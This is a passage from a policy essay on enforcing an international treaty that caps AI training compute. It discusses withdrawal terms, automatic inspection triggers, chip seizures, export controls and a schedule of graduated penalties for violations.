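Finke recommends four months' notice to protect the departing state. A country outside the treaty might acquire enough chips to match the leading signatories and begin building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to complete, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began could be free to compete by the time the outsider finished. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. MIRI's 12 months instead protects the states that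 stay. Which period is better depends mainly on whether the parties fear an outside competitor more than each other.

Finke would also give the agreement a fixed first term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This would let governments leave without a breach or an emergency, which might make cheating less tempting. However, Finke concedes that developers who expected the term to end would prepare for it, and that a state with a hidden programme could refuse an extension. One possible safeguard comes from the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, under which a state that gives notice of withdrawal during an armed conflict stays bound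 until the conflict ends. A compute treaty could similarly keep a state bound while inspectors investigated it.

### Agreeing on the consequences first

Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs but not cap them. He would still have the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. He proposes continuous checks during training, a rapid challenge process and graduated penalties, such as enhanced inspection or suspension of reciprocal market access. He writes that the regime provides "information, not a warning" if the other side learns of a run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

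Daley does not suggest where to draw the line for a significant breach, but his proposal would help with a recurring problem in the American history. Officials set the threshold after they had seen the evidence. If the treaty lists an undeclared cluster of a given size as significant, A cannot exaggerate the importance of a small one and B cannot dismiss a large one. B could keep each violation just below the line, so the parties would have to add up violations over time.

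Someone must also be willing to accuse the violator. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, observes that states tend not to request formal challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful patron. The paper reports results from a research sprint that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held in April 2026, and covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution about 47% of the time.

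They therefore propose automatic triggers. A monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services. An anomaly in its computing data would start a challenge inspection without any state having to accuse another, but it would not automatically lead to a penalty.

Such triggers can raise many false alarms. Suppose a country has 5,000 sites with enough power for a forbidden cluster, and three of them contain one. A trigger that catches 80% of real clusters and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sites would raise about 52 alarms, only two or three of them genuine. That is more than the MIRI draft's 20 inspections a year. An alarm should probably lead first to an automatic request for clarification, with inspectors visiting only the sites whose owners cannot explain it. Much of the value of Andersson Sundén and colleagues' proposal depends on how the triggers are calibrated,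 which they leave to later work.

### Which responses fit a compute cap

Extra inspection suits most violations because A usually knows too little about what happened, and inspection is a cheap, reversible way to find out more. Dunworth's range of enforcement measures also includes technical and legal help, which would suit a country that had missed some chips because it kept poor records.

Taking chips away is the response most specific to compute. It reduces the violator's capacity to offend again, and inspectors can verify it by counting chips. But if B loses only the chips it hid, it has little reason not to try. Suppose B hides 1,000 chips and expects inspectors to find them one time in four. If B values hidden and declared chips equally, it will gain on average unless it also loses at least 3,000 declared chips when caught. A penalty that large might be disproportionate as a countermeasure,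 but it would be on firmer ground if B had agreed to it in the treaty. Taking chips would not recover a model that B had already trained and copied, so inspectors would also need to demand the model and the records of its training.

Export controls would limit B's future capacity but would not affect the chips it already has. They would be easy to add to the web treaty as a graduated penalty, because it already presumes approval for chip sales between parties and denial for sales to outsiders. The Council could withdraw the presumption of approval from a violator until it complied, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state's rights to be suspended. This would work well against a country that imports all its chips, but less well against China, which makes many of its own.

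Economic sanctions are too slow to stop a training run, so they are mainly useful for persuading a government to admit inspectors or surrender hardware. Suspension needs the most care, because A has to choose which obligations to suspend. A could follow the American approach in the New START dispute, closing its own data centres to B's inspectors while keeping its training within the cap, or it could suspend the cap itself and be free to train beyond it.

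### Answering a run with a run

The traditional response to a violation in arms control is to match it. If B builds forbidden missiles, A builds some too, and neither can coerce the other. Matching would make sense for Daley's agreement, because both sides expect to keep developing AI and A only needs to remove B's lead.

Under the MIRI cap, A would restore parity by answering B's forbidden run with its own, but it would also add to the danger the treaty was meant to remove. Suppose each run has an independent 5% chance of producing an AI that nobody can control. A's run would raise the chance that at least one does so from 5% to about 9.8%.

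The best argument for matching B's run is that the risks of the two runs may not be independent. If B's model turns out to be controllable, a run of the same size with the same methods is probably less dangerous than B's was. But A is unlikely to know B's methods, and a model that seems controllable in its first weeks may not be. B might also respond to A's run with a larger one, so it matters whether A means to match B once or has given up on the cap.

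A may have reason to threaten to match B's violation even if it would rather not do so. If B cheats to get ahead, it has much less to gain when it knows that A could catch up within weeks. The threat would not deter a government that thinks superintelligence is safe and wants it regardless of who else has it. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A leader who believes the draft's preamble should nearly always prefer to stop B's project, and the treaty should make that the easier choice by having inspections and chip seizures ready to use.

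### Automatic or discretionary

Automatic consequences are faster and harder to block than discretionary ones. They spare smaller states from confronting a powerful one and make the penalty for cheating clear beforehand. Discretion lets the parties make allowances for mistakes and strike bargains. Had the ABM Treaty ended automatically when the United States found the Krasnoyarsk radar, Washington could not have used the threat of declaring a material breach to get the radar dismantled.

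Whether a consequence should be automatic depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An unnecessary inspection wastes a few days, so inspections can follow automatically from a trigger. A mistaken shutdown of a country's data centres could interrupt hospitals and banks, so people should decide whether to order one. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification devices that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That caution applies strongly to the remote switches Scher and colleagues mention, since a faulty sensor or a hacker could set off an automatic one.

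The table sketches a schedule on these lines. The numbers are illustrative.

| Violation | Follows without a vote | Needs a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Late or mistaken declaration | Correction and one extra inspection | Nothing, unless repeated |
| Undeclared cluster of 17 to 200 H100-equivalents | Inspection; the chips move to a monitored site | Surrender of further chips |
| Larger undeclared cluster, or inspectors refused for more than three days | Inspections at related sites; a freeze on chip transfers to the violator | Surrender of further chips; sanctions |
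| Training run above the cap | The run stops; the cluster powers down; inspectors get the model and its records | Sanctions; wider limits on the violator's computing |

The responses in the middle column would have to be in the treaty's main text. If the drafters left them to the technical body, either member of Scher and colleagues' Council could veto them, so the accused would again control the outcome. B could still refuse to comply, but its refusal would be visible within days, and the agreed penalties would apply without A having to prove what the hidden chips had been doing.
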